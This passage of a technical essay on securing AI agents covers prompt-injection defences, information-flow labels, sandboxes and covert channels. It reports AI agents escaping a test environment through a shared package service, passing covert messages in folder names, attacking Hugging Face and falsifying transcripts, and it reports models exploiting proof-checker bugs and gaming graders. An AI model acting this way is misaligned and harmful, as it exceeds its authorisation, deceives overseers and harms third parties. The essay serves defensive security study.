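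The first two agents followed their plans because their privileged models never received the database text. Then the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats requests from the coordinator as trusted, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a plan with an extra step that sent the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask for, any such hierarchy with an untrusted data source can fail this way.

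The repair splits each request into an instruction that must not depend on any tool's output and a set of variables that the receiving model cannot read. On the paper's multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate over five models was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and zero with the repair. The attacks were again a fixed set, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the example is better evidence than the averages. If the invoice company gave reading and paying to separate agents, the repair would let free text reach the paying agent's tools without reaching its planner.

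### Six patterns, and what each gives up

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends six designs, of which CaMeL is the most elaborate. All six restrict an agent that has taken in untrusted text so that the text cannot trigger a harmful action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each design gives up some of what such an agent can do.

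| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. | It cannot react to what it finds. |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside data. | It cannot change course, and outside data can still alter what the calls contain. |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which other software or another model combines. | No model sees two documents together, and a document can still misrepresent itself. |
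| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted text only by variable name. | The planner cannot read the text it is working on. |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program in advance, as in CaMeL. | The program must foresee every case, and outside data can still alter its contents. |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply. | The reply cannot draw on details of the request. |

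Map-reduce suits the invoice assistant best. A fresh model instance reads each email and returns a supplier number and an amount, and ordinary code does the rest. Since the job is the same every day, a programmer can write that code once, and the company doesn't need a privileged model to plan the work. But the assistant can no longer handle unusual emails, such as one correcting last week's invoice, so those have to go to a clerk.

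### Rules of thumb

Many developers will not track a label for each value, and several popular rules amount to flow control with one label for the whole agent. In 2025 Willison warned of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can make an agent with all three send them private data, and removing any one prevents this. The rule is easy to apply but covers only data theft. For example, an attacker who wants the company to pay a false invoice does not need the assistant to have any private data.

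Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is broader. It allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised. The invoice assistant has all three, since it reads strangers' emails, looks up bank details and proposes payments whose reference lines outsiders will read.

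The rule is less precise than labels and can be too strict or too lenient. The map-reduce version would break it if the company counted that version as one agent, even though no free text from an email reaches the payment tool. If the company counted the parts as separate agents, each could satisfy the rule while text flowed from one to the next, as in the job applicants' case. An agent with only two of the properties can also do damage, for instance by following instructions on a web page to delete public files.

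David C took from Willison and Bista the rule that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote what it is reading. This rule is the closest to formal flow control. It corresponds to the label W, the set of people who could have written a value. When the model has read text from several people, it may do only what every one of them is allowed to do, and it regains its privileges only in a new conversation without that text.

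### Ways out of label creep

Starting fresh conversations is the simplest remedy and the easiest for a company to use today. The language of Garby and colleagues has commands to create a branch of a conversation, use it for one piece of reading and then discard it, so each model call carries only the labels of the data it received. *Language-Based Agent Control* similarly lets a subagent that reads untrusted data keep its tools, and uses labels to restrict its calls after the reading. Neither approach helps when a single decision needs data from many sources.

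Designers can also spread a task over more agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without any language model. They generated random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sources of secret data, and counted how many calls then ran under a secret label. The count fell when agents could pass data directly to each other, and when a few agents held all the secret tools. It was higher when everything passed through a central coordinator, a common arrangement, because the coordinator picks up the label of everything it relays. Adding agents also lowered the count, but in a fully connected network the number of links to monitor grows with the square of the number of agents. Even the best arrangement left many calls restricted, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that declassification is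 needed to reduce the restrictions further.

A more ambitious approach is to find out which inputs influenced an output and keep only their labels. Costa and colleagues describe a method that looks for a subset of the messages sufficient for a comparable answer, then has the model answer again from that subset alone. The new answer can safely drop the other labels unless the omitted messages affected the choice of subset. *Sightline* (2026) estimates the influence instead. For an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels but missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. If that rate held for the invoice assistant, about 39 of its 1,000 daily emails would lose a label they should have kept. The method kept the labels in almost all the attacks tested, but an attacker who knows how the estimate works can look for text that influences the model without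 appearing to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also proposes, as open research problems, labels that record how much information flowed and methods for tracing influence through the model's internal workings.

Exceptions are still the most effective way to recover lost tasks, but they are also the easiest to misuse. Without endorsements, the share of banking tasks that Randori completed fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. But the model that writes Randori's plan also writes the endorsements. It writes them before it sees any outside data, so text in an email cannot cause it to add one, and the proof guarantees that an endorsement does not weaken the protection of secrets. Nothing guarantees that the endorsement is wise, however, and the two attacks that succeeded against Randori both depended on one. The invoice company could instead name the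 few exceptions itself, such as a lookup in the supplier records, and leave all others to a clerk.

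## Isolation when the confined component can look for weaknesses

A reference monitor and a label tracker control only what passes through them. Many agents also write and run their own code, which can try to reach files, machines and networks directly. Developers therefore run this code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. If the invoice assistant could run short programs on suppliers' spreadsheets, the company would need a sandbox, because one of those programs might otherwise bypass the monitor and contact the payment system directly.

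### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. A faulty program leaves evidence in its wrong results, but a leak usually leaves none. Lampson wanted rules that would stop any program from leaking, even if they also stopped some honest programs from working.

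The program can leak data in obvious ways, such as storing them until its owner next calls it, writing them to a file, or sending them in a message. The owner also receives a bill for the program's use, and the program can encode a few bits in the amount.

A subtler leak needs only permission to read a file. Suppose the system won't let one program open a file for writing while another has it open for reading. The confined program opens the file to signal 1 and leaves it closed to signal 0. An accomplice program tries to open the file for writing and learns the bit from whether the attempt succeeds. With two more files to signal when each side is ready, the pair can transfer any amount of data without writing any of it to a file. The confined program can also vary how heavily it loads the machine while the accomplice measures the slowdown. That channel is noisy and may be very slow, but a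 suitable code gets the data through.

Lampson called a path that nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the machine, a covert channel. Later writers extended the term to stored state such as file locks. He proposed several rules for closing such paths:

- **Total isolation.** A confined program calls no other program. This is sufficient if the program also keeps no memory between uses, but impractical, since even reading a file involves a call to the operating system.
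- **Transitivity.** If a confined program calls another program, that program must be either trusted or confined as well.
- **Masking.** Where a channel has to stay open, the customer decides what goes into it. For example, the customer works out the bill from a published price list.

Where masking is impractical, the customer can limit how much data the channel carries. Suppose the invoice assistant chooses whether each payment leaves in the morning or the afternoon. Each payment can then carry one bit to the payee, so 67 payments are enough to reveal another supplier's 20-digit account number. The payment system can mask this channel by sending every payment at five o'clock.

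Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. The problem is worse when the confined program can search for channels itself.

### What each kind of sandbox trusts

The common kinds of isolation differ mainly in what they leave inside the trusted computing base.

| Type | How it separates programs | What must work correctly |
|---|---|---|
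| Process sandbox | The operating system restricts the files a program may open and the requests it may make. | The whole kernel and the list of permissions |
| Container | The operating system gives a group of programs its own view of files, processes and network. | The same kernel, the software that manages containers, and their settings |
| Virtual machine | A hypervisor gives the group simulated hardware, on which it runs its own kernel. | The hypervisor, the simulated devices and the processor |
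| Physical separation | The group has a computer to itself, with no network connection. | The people and storage media that carry data in and out |

In a process sandbox or a container, the program sends its requests to the same kernel that protects everything else on the machine. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, thousands of times as many as seL4. No machine uses all of that code, but the part in use is still far too large to test completely. A virtual machine gives the program its own kernel, outside the trusted computing base, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break the hypervisor.

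*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) reports that the largest cloud providers typically use small virtual machines or similar barriers, while much open-source agent software relies on ordinary containers. It also cites advice from the UK's NCSC, which considers a shared kernel generally too weak a boundary by itself. The NCSC recommends at least a hypervisor, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

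Physical separation removes the shared software, but most agents cannot work that way. An invoice assistant on a disconnected computer would receive no email. If a clerk carried files to it and brought results back, the clerk would become part of the isolation boundary.

### The assumption that the program is fixed

Designers of sandboxes have long expected hostile programs. A web browser, for instance, runs code from every site its user visits. But a hostile program usually carries only the methods of escape that its author, having studied the sandbox beforehand, thought likely to work. If an unexpected patch blocks these methods, the program fails and does not devise another. A human attacker who controls the program remotely can adapt, but needs a connection to it and has limited time.

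An agent with a command line can study the sandbox from inside. It can list the installed software, try a program, read the error message and write a new program in response, and thousands of copies can do this at once. An unusual setup that stops an attack written in advance may therefore only delay an agent that can examine the setup. Developers cannot easily remove this ability through training, because an agent needs the same skills to repair a broken program.

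### How well models find flaws

Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), built a benchmark of 18 tasks to measure this. Each task puts the model in a container with a known weakness, such as a careless setting or a flaw in the container software or the kernel. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined. The model is told to escape but not which weakness to use, and it succeeds if it reads a particular file outside the container.

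Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The leading models of 2025 usually succeeded at tasks that would take an expert less than half an hour, many of which involved careless settings. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at the third of five difficulty levels, and no model succeeded at the top two. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

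Within two months of publication, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, which Marchand and colleagues attribute to the model's own attacks. Part of the gain may come from the larger token budget, since the newer models could use 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as before. In the original tests, success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. A sandbox that withstands a test with a small token budget may therefore fail when the model can use more.

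AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a wider range of attacks and calls the model a step up from its predecessors. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved 73% of expert-level challenges. In three of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack that took over a simulated company network with no active defenders or security monitoring.

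The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capabilities from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, although it is unclear whether they mark a new trend or a single jump.

These results show that a container with careless settings or missing patches is a poor barrier against a current frontier model. They are much weaker evidence about a patched virtual machine with few connections, because Marchand and colleagues planted known flaws and left attacks on the hypervisor out of scope. They also told the models to escape, so the benchmark does not measure how often a model would try without being asked. Low scores can understate what a model can do, because some models stop early. GPT-5.2 stopped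 before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures.

### Why shared services are often the weak point

An agent that cannot reach anything outside its sandbox can do little useful work. A programming agent, for example, needs software packages from the internet. Companies often block direct connections and run an internal package service that downloads packages and keeps copies. This gives security staff one service to watch instead of thousands of connections.

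But the service can reach the internet. If an agent can choose which address the service fetches, the service becomes a confused deputy, and the block on direct connections no longer confines the agent. The service can also connect sandboxes that are supposed to be separate, if agents in different sandboxes can read and write the same storage.

Under Lampson's transitivity rule, the company must either trust the package service or confine it. Trusting it adds a large, general-purpose program to the trusted computing base. To confine it, the company must restrict it to a fixed list of sources and give each sandbox either its own copy or access that leaves no trace other sandboxes can read. The invoice company can avoid the problem in its spreadsheet tool by installing the packages it needs in advance, removing the network connection, and starting a fresh virtual machine for each email.

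### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment through a shared package service and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet access and got software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran.

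The trouble had begun during training on 12 May, when an agent that could not obtain a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same Artifactory credentials, so they could do this without exploiting a flaw. By 26 May, agents were also using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

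In late June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. After an alert on 27 June, staff found the message exchange and the agents' use of Artifactory as a route into the network, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

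The agents' activity made Artifactory unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential and blocked the vulnerable routes, then resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board, this time writing their messages in the names of folders. Lampson had warned that, although the techniques for closing a storage channel are fairly simple, someone first has to identify every kind of storage the system provides.

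*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that agents could create these folders with only the permissions needed to install packages. As METR understands it, Artifactory is not designed to keep its users apart. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents and began to contain them.

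No outsider directed the agents. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI says that the agents were trying to find solutions online, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

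### Which principles failed

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape to violations of three security principles. OpenAI lacked complete mediation, because its network restrictions stopped the agents' direct connections but not the requests Artifactory made on their behalf. OpenAI did not control information flow, because runs that were meant to be separate could read and write the same storage. It violated least privilege, because access intended for installing packages let agents contact arbitrary internet addresses.

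Events on 9 July support this explanation. An agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and then tried to reach the internet. Although the sandbox had failed, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent got out by exploiting Artifactory instead. Independent limits on Artifactory's outgoing connections might have stopped it.

The principles do not explain everything. Several of the flaws in Artifactory were unknown until the agents found them, whereas the flaws planted in Marchand and colleagues' benchmark had already been published. The agents also used more familiar weaknesses, including a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel that let them escape from a container on 19 July. Timely patching would have prevented that escape.

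A sandbox should also keep agents away from the record of what they did. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications, made with a technique that substituted a different command for the one shown. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true if those logs come from outside the sandbox, where a company should keep them.

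OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk model code and puts two independent layers of network controls around them. It has removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes. High-risk workloads may still use a new service that supplies cached internet content for specific purposes. That service deserves close scrutiny because in May agents used OpenAI's existing web cache to write to Hugging Face and set up a relay there. The new service will confine agents better than the existing cache only if they cannot use it to send data or choose arbitrary destinations.

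### Tests connected to real networks

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed in 2026 that they had left test environments connected to real networks. These were configuration failures. An agent in such an environment can reach those networks without breaking out of a sandbox, and if told to attack a practice target, it may attack a real system without recognising that it is real.

Configuration errors are easy to make, even for specialists. While Marchand and colleagues were developing their benchmark, models found four unintended ways out. Two used unchanged default login credentials. The researchers also describe a 2024 incident in which OpenAI's o1 model found a wrongly exposed control interface during a hacking test and used it to read protected files.

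Testers can catch many such errors by trying to reach forbidden addresses from inside the sandbox before each run. They also need to repeat the check after the surrounding network changes. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEval, a set of tests for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access in an evaluation system.

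These failures say little about whether isolation can withstand more capable models, since a simple malicious program could also have used an open connection.

### Can isolation keep up with capability?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will find and exploit weaknesses in any mechanism meant to confine it, and cites a September 2026 post by the cryptographer Matthew Green. The case for this view is strong because most useful sandboxes depend on software too large to prove correct, which probably contains flaws. An agent may need only one flaw, whereas the defenders must close every path, including covert channels nobody has listed.

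The paper argues that the July incident does not show that containment is inherently ineffective, because OpenAI had not applied the principles across the whole boundary. It acknowledges that doing so is difficult, especially where containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

This reply fits the incident, but it could also explain away any future escape. Every escape uses either a path that nobody checked or a component that did not work, so someone can always say afterwards that a principle was not properly implemented. The objection is just as hard to test if "sufficiently capable" only means "able to escape".

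In a fair test, the defenders would first describe the boundary, including every permitted channel and every component that must work for it to hold. The testers would then give the strongest models the source code, a large budget and a reward for escaping. Escapes through channels missing from the description would support the reply, because the defenders could add those channels to the description and close them. The objection would gain support if successive models kept breaking a small, well-patched hypervisor with no shared services.

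The trend would be more informative than any single result. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so a small boundary that changes little should yield fewer new flaws over time. If it does not, better models help attackers more than defenders. A verified kernel such as seL4 would be a particularly useful case, because its proof would leave hardware, timing and configuration as the main places to search.

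Current evidence does not settle the dispute, because most of it concerns ordinary containers, planted flaws or a large shared service. In July, agents gained full control inside a customer's container at Modal, a cloud company, but Modal says that its platform and isolation were not compromised. However, the agents were using the container to reach other systems and may have had no reason to attack Modal itself.

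Even if 1,000 independent attempts produced no escape, the true escape rate could be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. At a rate of 0.3%, 10,000 agents would produce about 30 escapes. If the agents can communicate, the first to escape can tell the others how.

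## Checking the output instead of the component: proof checkers and fallback controllers

A sandbox limits what a component can reach, but the component is useful only if someone acts on its output. For some tasks, a small program can check each output so thoroughly that nobody has to trust the component that produced it.

### Answers that come with evidence

Suppose a manager wants to split the staff into two teams so that no two people who have quarrelled are on the same team. If a program answers "yes", it can list the teams, and anyone can check the list against the quarrels. To support a "no", it can name an odd-numbered ring of people, such as Anna, Ben and Carla, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Neighbours in the ring would have to be on different teams, which is impossible with an odd number. Mehlhorn's *Certifying Algorithms* uses the same problem, stated as colouring a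 network with two colours.

A certifying algorithm supplies evidence that its output is correct. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) defines it as an algorithm that takes an input x and returns an output y with a certificate w, which the user checks before relying on y. The checker must never accept a wrong answer, whatever certificate comes with it.

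Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted the method for LEDA, a library of algorithms they had announced in 1989. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) reports that some LEDA programs had turned out to be wrong, including one that tested whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines. Most programs this complex are impractical to verify formally, but a good certificate makes the checker simple enough to verify (Max Planck Institute for Informatics, *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*). Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* reports machine-checked proofs for checkers from LEDA.

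A certificate protects the user from wrong answers, but if the program is faulty and the checker rejects its answer, the user has no answer at all.

### Programs that carry proofs

Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), applied the idea to whole programs from untrusted sources. An operating system may want to run an outsider's program inside its own kernel for speed, where the usual memory protection does not apply. One example is a packet filter, which picks out the network messages that an application wants to receive. The method has four steps:

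1. The host publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each.
2. The producer writes the program and attaches a proof that it meets the policy.
3. The host works out from the program it has received what needs proving, and checks that the attached proof proves it.
4. The host runs the program as often as it likes, without further checks.

Suppose the policy lets a filter read only the bytes of the current packet, and the host guarantees that every packet has at least 64 bytes. If the filter reads byte 23, counting from zero, the producer must prove that 23 < n for every packet length n ≥ 64, which takes one line. If the filter reads byte 80, no proof exists, because a packet may have only 64 bytes. The producer can fix this by making the filter check the packet's length first.

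If an attacker alters the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program still meets the policy and is safe to run. The host therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program. A signature on a model's weights, by contrast, identifies only the developer.

Necula's packet filters ran about ten times as fast as equivalents in the interpreted language that operating systems used for packet filtering, and the host needed only a few milliseconds to check each proof. Producing the proofs was harder. Necula doubted that ordinary program verification would scale to realistic programs and hoped compilers would generate the proofs instead.

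Language models are now another source of proofs. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker for small programs that users load into the Linux kernel, a modern version of Necula's case. Its developers used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to help write the checker and the Lean proofs that it is sound and stays within fixed limits on time and memory. Lean checks all of those proofs, so the developers do not rely on the AI tools to get them right.

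### Models as authors of proofs

In Lean, an author states a theorem and writes a proof in a convenient language. Other software translates the proof into a much more detailed form, and a core program called the kernel checks every step of it. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) says that the result is as trustworthy as the kernel. This holds even if the author is careless, dishonest or a language model.

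The same arrangement works for software. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether off-the-shelf models could write programs and prove that the programs met given formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of problems in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. On the simpler task of writing only the proof in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

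*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents helped to verify the whole of xv6, a small operating system kernel, in 102 days. The seL4 project took about 25 person-years, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because calendar days don't account for the number of people or the cost of computing. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of code and its proof has about 1.6 million, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code, compared with about 27 for seL4. Nobody has to read the proof, because the proof assistant Rocq checks it. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. It also uncovered one in the processor model that the proof depends on, so trust in that model is a substantial assumption.

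In August 2026, Claude agents working largely on their own wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and the comparator tool confirmed that the proved theorem matches the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main community library.

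A company could use the same method for the software around its agent. A model could write the monitor that checks the invoice assistant's payments, along with a proof that the monitor never approves a payment to an account missing from the supplier records. Neither the model that wrote the monitor nor the one that proposes the payments would then be part of the trusted computing base for that guarantee. The company would still have to trust the supplier records, the proof checker and the statement of what the monitor does.

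### When the proof is about the wrong thing

The seL4 developers' warning about specifications applies here too. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) advises reviewing the statement of a theorem even when Lean has checked the proof.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. The specification mistakenly requires only that the result is not negative, so the verifier accepts the program even though it returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

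To measure how often proofs establish too little, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system for verified code with Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts at simple programming problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no condition on their result. For those programs, Dafny had confirmed properties such as termination, but not that the answers were right. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs stated a condition that referred to a separately written specification. The researchers note that a condition written directly into the program can also be meaningful, so the 1.9% does not estimate how many proofs were useful. They blame the way people report such results, not the earlier system, whose prompts never asked for conditions.

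The team's own system requires every program to refer to a specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified Rust programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Faulty specifications are the most likely cause, though errors in translation or in the tests would produce the same failures. On the second benchmark, the system succeeded from start to finish in only 7.8% of attempts.

A formal proof can also differ from the text that people read. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, as both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the error is probably not fatal, but readers cannot rely on the Lean check as evidence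 that the paper's argument is correct.

### Attacks on the checker

A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a false theorem. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar used one to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. According to Lean's release notes (Lean, 2026), the bug could get any theorem accepted, even through comparator, the recommended check for possibly dishonest proofs.

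The false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that the two checkers had unrelated bugs and that the proof was built to pass both. Kumar, who used AI assistance, believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

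More cases followed within weeks. In August, Lean fixed two bugs. A bogus proof that exploited the first had also got past nanoda, but nanoda caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent had produced for the second. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw outside the kernel that made a meaningless proof of the theorem look checked.

A model may find such a bug in training, where a false proof that passes earns the same reward as a real one. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to prove theorems, relied on an old bug in one of Lean's commands. The paper also warns about a convenient option that proves a step by running compiled code. This option adds the whole compiler to the trusted computing base, and known compiler bugs have produced proofs of false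 statements.

Lean's designers did not build it to withstand hostile authors. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two practitioners bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written proof will pass comparator within a year and survive at least 48 hours of expert discussion. Both expect more soundness bugs. The one who expects such a proof to pass says it is unclear whether OpenAI deliberately searched for all the bugs it reported, or whether its models found some while cheating in training. The other argues that any exploit of the kernel must appear in an exported file of plain data, which experts can examine safely with many different tools. That is a good argument for a famous theorem, which attracts experts, but a much weaker one for a proof about one company's payment software, which perhaps nobody outside the company will open.

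*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists three remedies: a second check by an independent verifier, a proof that the kernel is correct, and a kernel small enough for people to inspect. The last remedy applies Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor to a proof checker.

### Results nobody has formalised

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction used in two others. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven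 relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results in OpenAI's 700 AI-generated mathematical works to turn out correct or repairable, but is concerned about the majority that nobody has checked in Lean, a proof checker. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, avoids relying on unchecked proofs in *FrontierMath Erdos* by accepting only formal proofs as solutions to open problems.

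Outputs are easier to check in mathematics because a theorem has an exact statement that someone can eventually formalise. Most of what an agent produces in an office, such as summaries, replies and recommendations, has no comparable specification to check against.

### The Simplex architecture

If a vehicle needs a steering command within half a second and the checker rejects the one it gets, it needs another command to use instead. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a design for this situation. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

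Sha illustrated the principle with sorting. A fast but complicated program sorts a list, and a simple program checks that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails or time runs out, a slow, verified program sorts the original list. The result is always correct, even if the fast program only shuffles the list at random.

For a machine that moves, the Simplex architecture applies the same principle at every decision:

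1. A complex, unverified controller proposes an action.
2. A verified monitor predicts the state in which that action would leave the machine by the next decision.
3. The monitor tests whether a simple, verified controller could still bring the machine to safety from there.
4. If so, the machine carries out the proposal. If not, the simple controller takes over.

The Boeing 777, one of Sha's examples, has a sophisticated main flight controller backed by a simpler one based on the older 747.

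Suppose a driverless vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle. It can brake at b = 5 metres per second squared, so from a speed v it needs v²/2b metres to stop. The monitor decides every T = 0.5 seconds. If the complex controller proposes an acceleration a, the vehicle will travel vT + ½aT² before the next decision and then have a speed of v + aT. The monitor allows the proposal only if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

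d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b.

The table follows the vehicle from a distance of 60 metres.

| Time | Distance | Speed | Proposal | Predicted distance and speed | Needed to stop from there | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 20 m/s | accelerate at 2 m/s² | 49.75 m, 21 m/s | 44.1 m | allow |
| 0.5 s | 49.75 m | 21 m/s | hold speed | 39.25 m, 21 m/s | 44.1 m | refuse and brake |

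The simple controller stops the vehicle 5.65 metres short of the obstacle. If the monitor had waited for one more decision, the vehicle would have started braking almost five metres too late.

The guarantee has a short proof. A state is recoverable if the distance to the obstacle is at least the stopping distance, v²/2b. Full braking keeps a recoverable state recoverable because it reduces both distances by the same amount. The monitor allows any other action only if the next state is also recoverable. A vehicle that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one and never hits the obstacle. The proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so it holds even if the controller is a neural network that nobody understands, or one that picks actions that would cause a crash.

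The proof depends on road conditions. On ice the vehicle might brake at only 2 metres per second squared, and from 21 metres per second it would need about 110 metres to stop. The guarantee also fails if an obstacle moves towards the vehicle or a sensor misjudges the distance. Engineers can assume worse brakes and slower decisions, but this makes the monitor more restrictive. With one decision a second, it would block the first acceleration at any distance below 69.4 metres, compared with 54.35 metres in the example.

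### Aircraft and learned controllers

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. Its best-known success is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014. It supervises the pilot, who cannot be formally verified either. It continually predicts the path of an emergency climb and compares it with a map of the terrain. When that climb is about to become the only way to avoid the ground, the system levels the wings and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. Its designers put staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing collisions, because pilots would switch off a system that interfered with normal flying.

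In 2020 a team led by Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace applied run-time assurance to a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway during taxiing. The team combined several monitors with high-assurance components built using formal methods, and showed that the system could keep the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. The demonstration covered one narrow task, so it provides little evidence about how often such monitors fail or intervene unnecessarily.

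In 2018, a team including Mohammed Alshiekh and Roderick Bloem introduced shielding, a related method for reinforcement learning. A learner improves by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. The shield is a program that computes in advance which actions are safe. It starts with every state that does not break the safety rule, then repeatedly removes states from which no action is certain to lead to a state still in the set. Once there are no more states to remove, it permits only actions that stay within the set.

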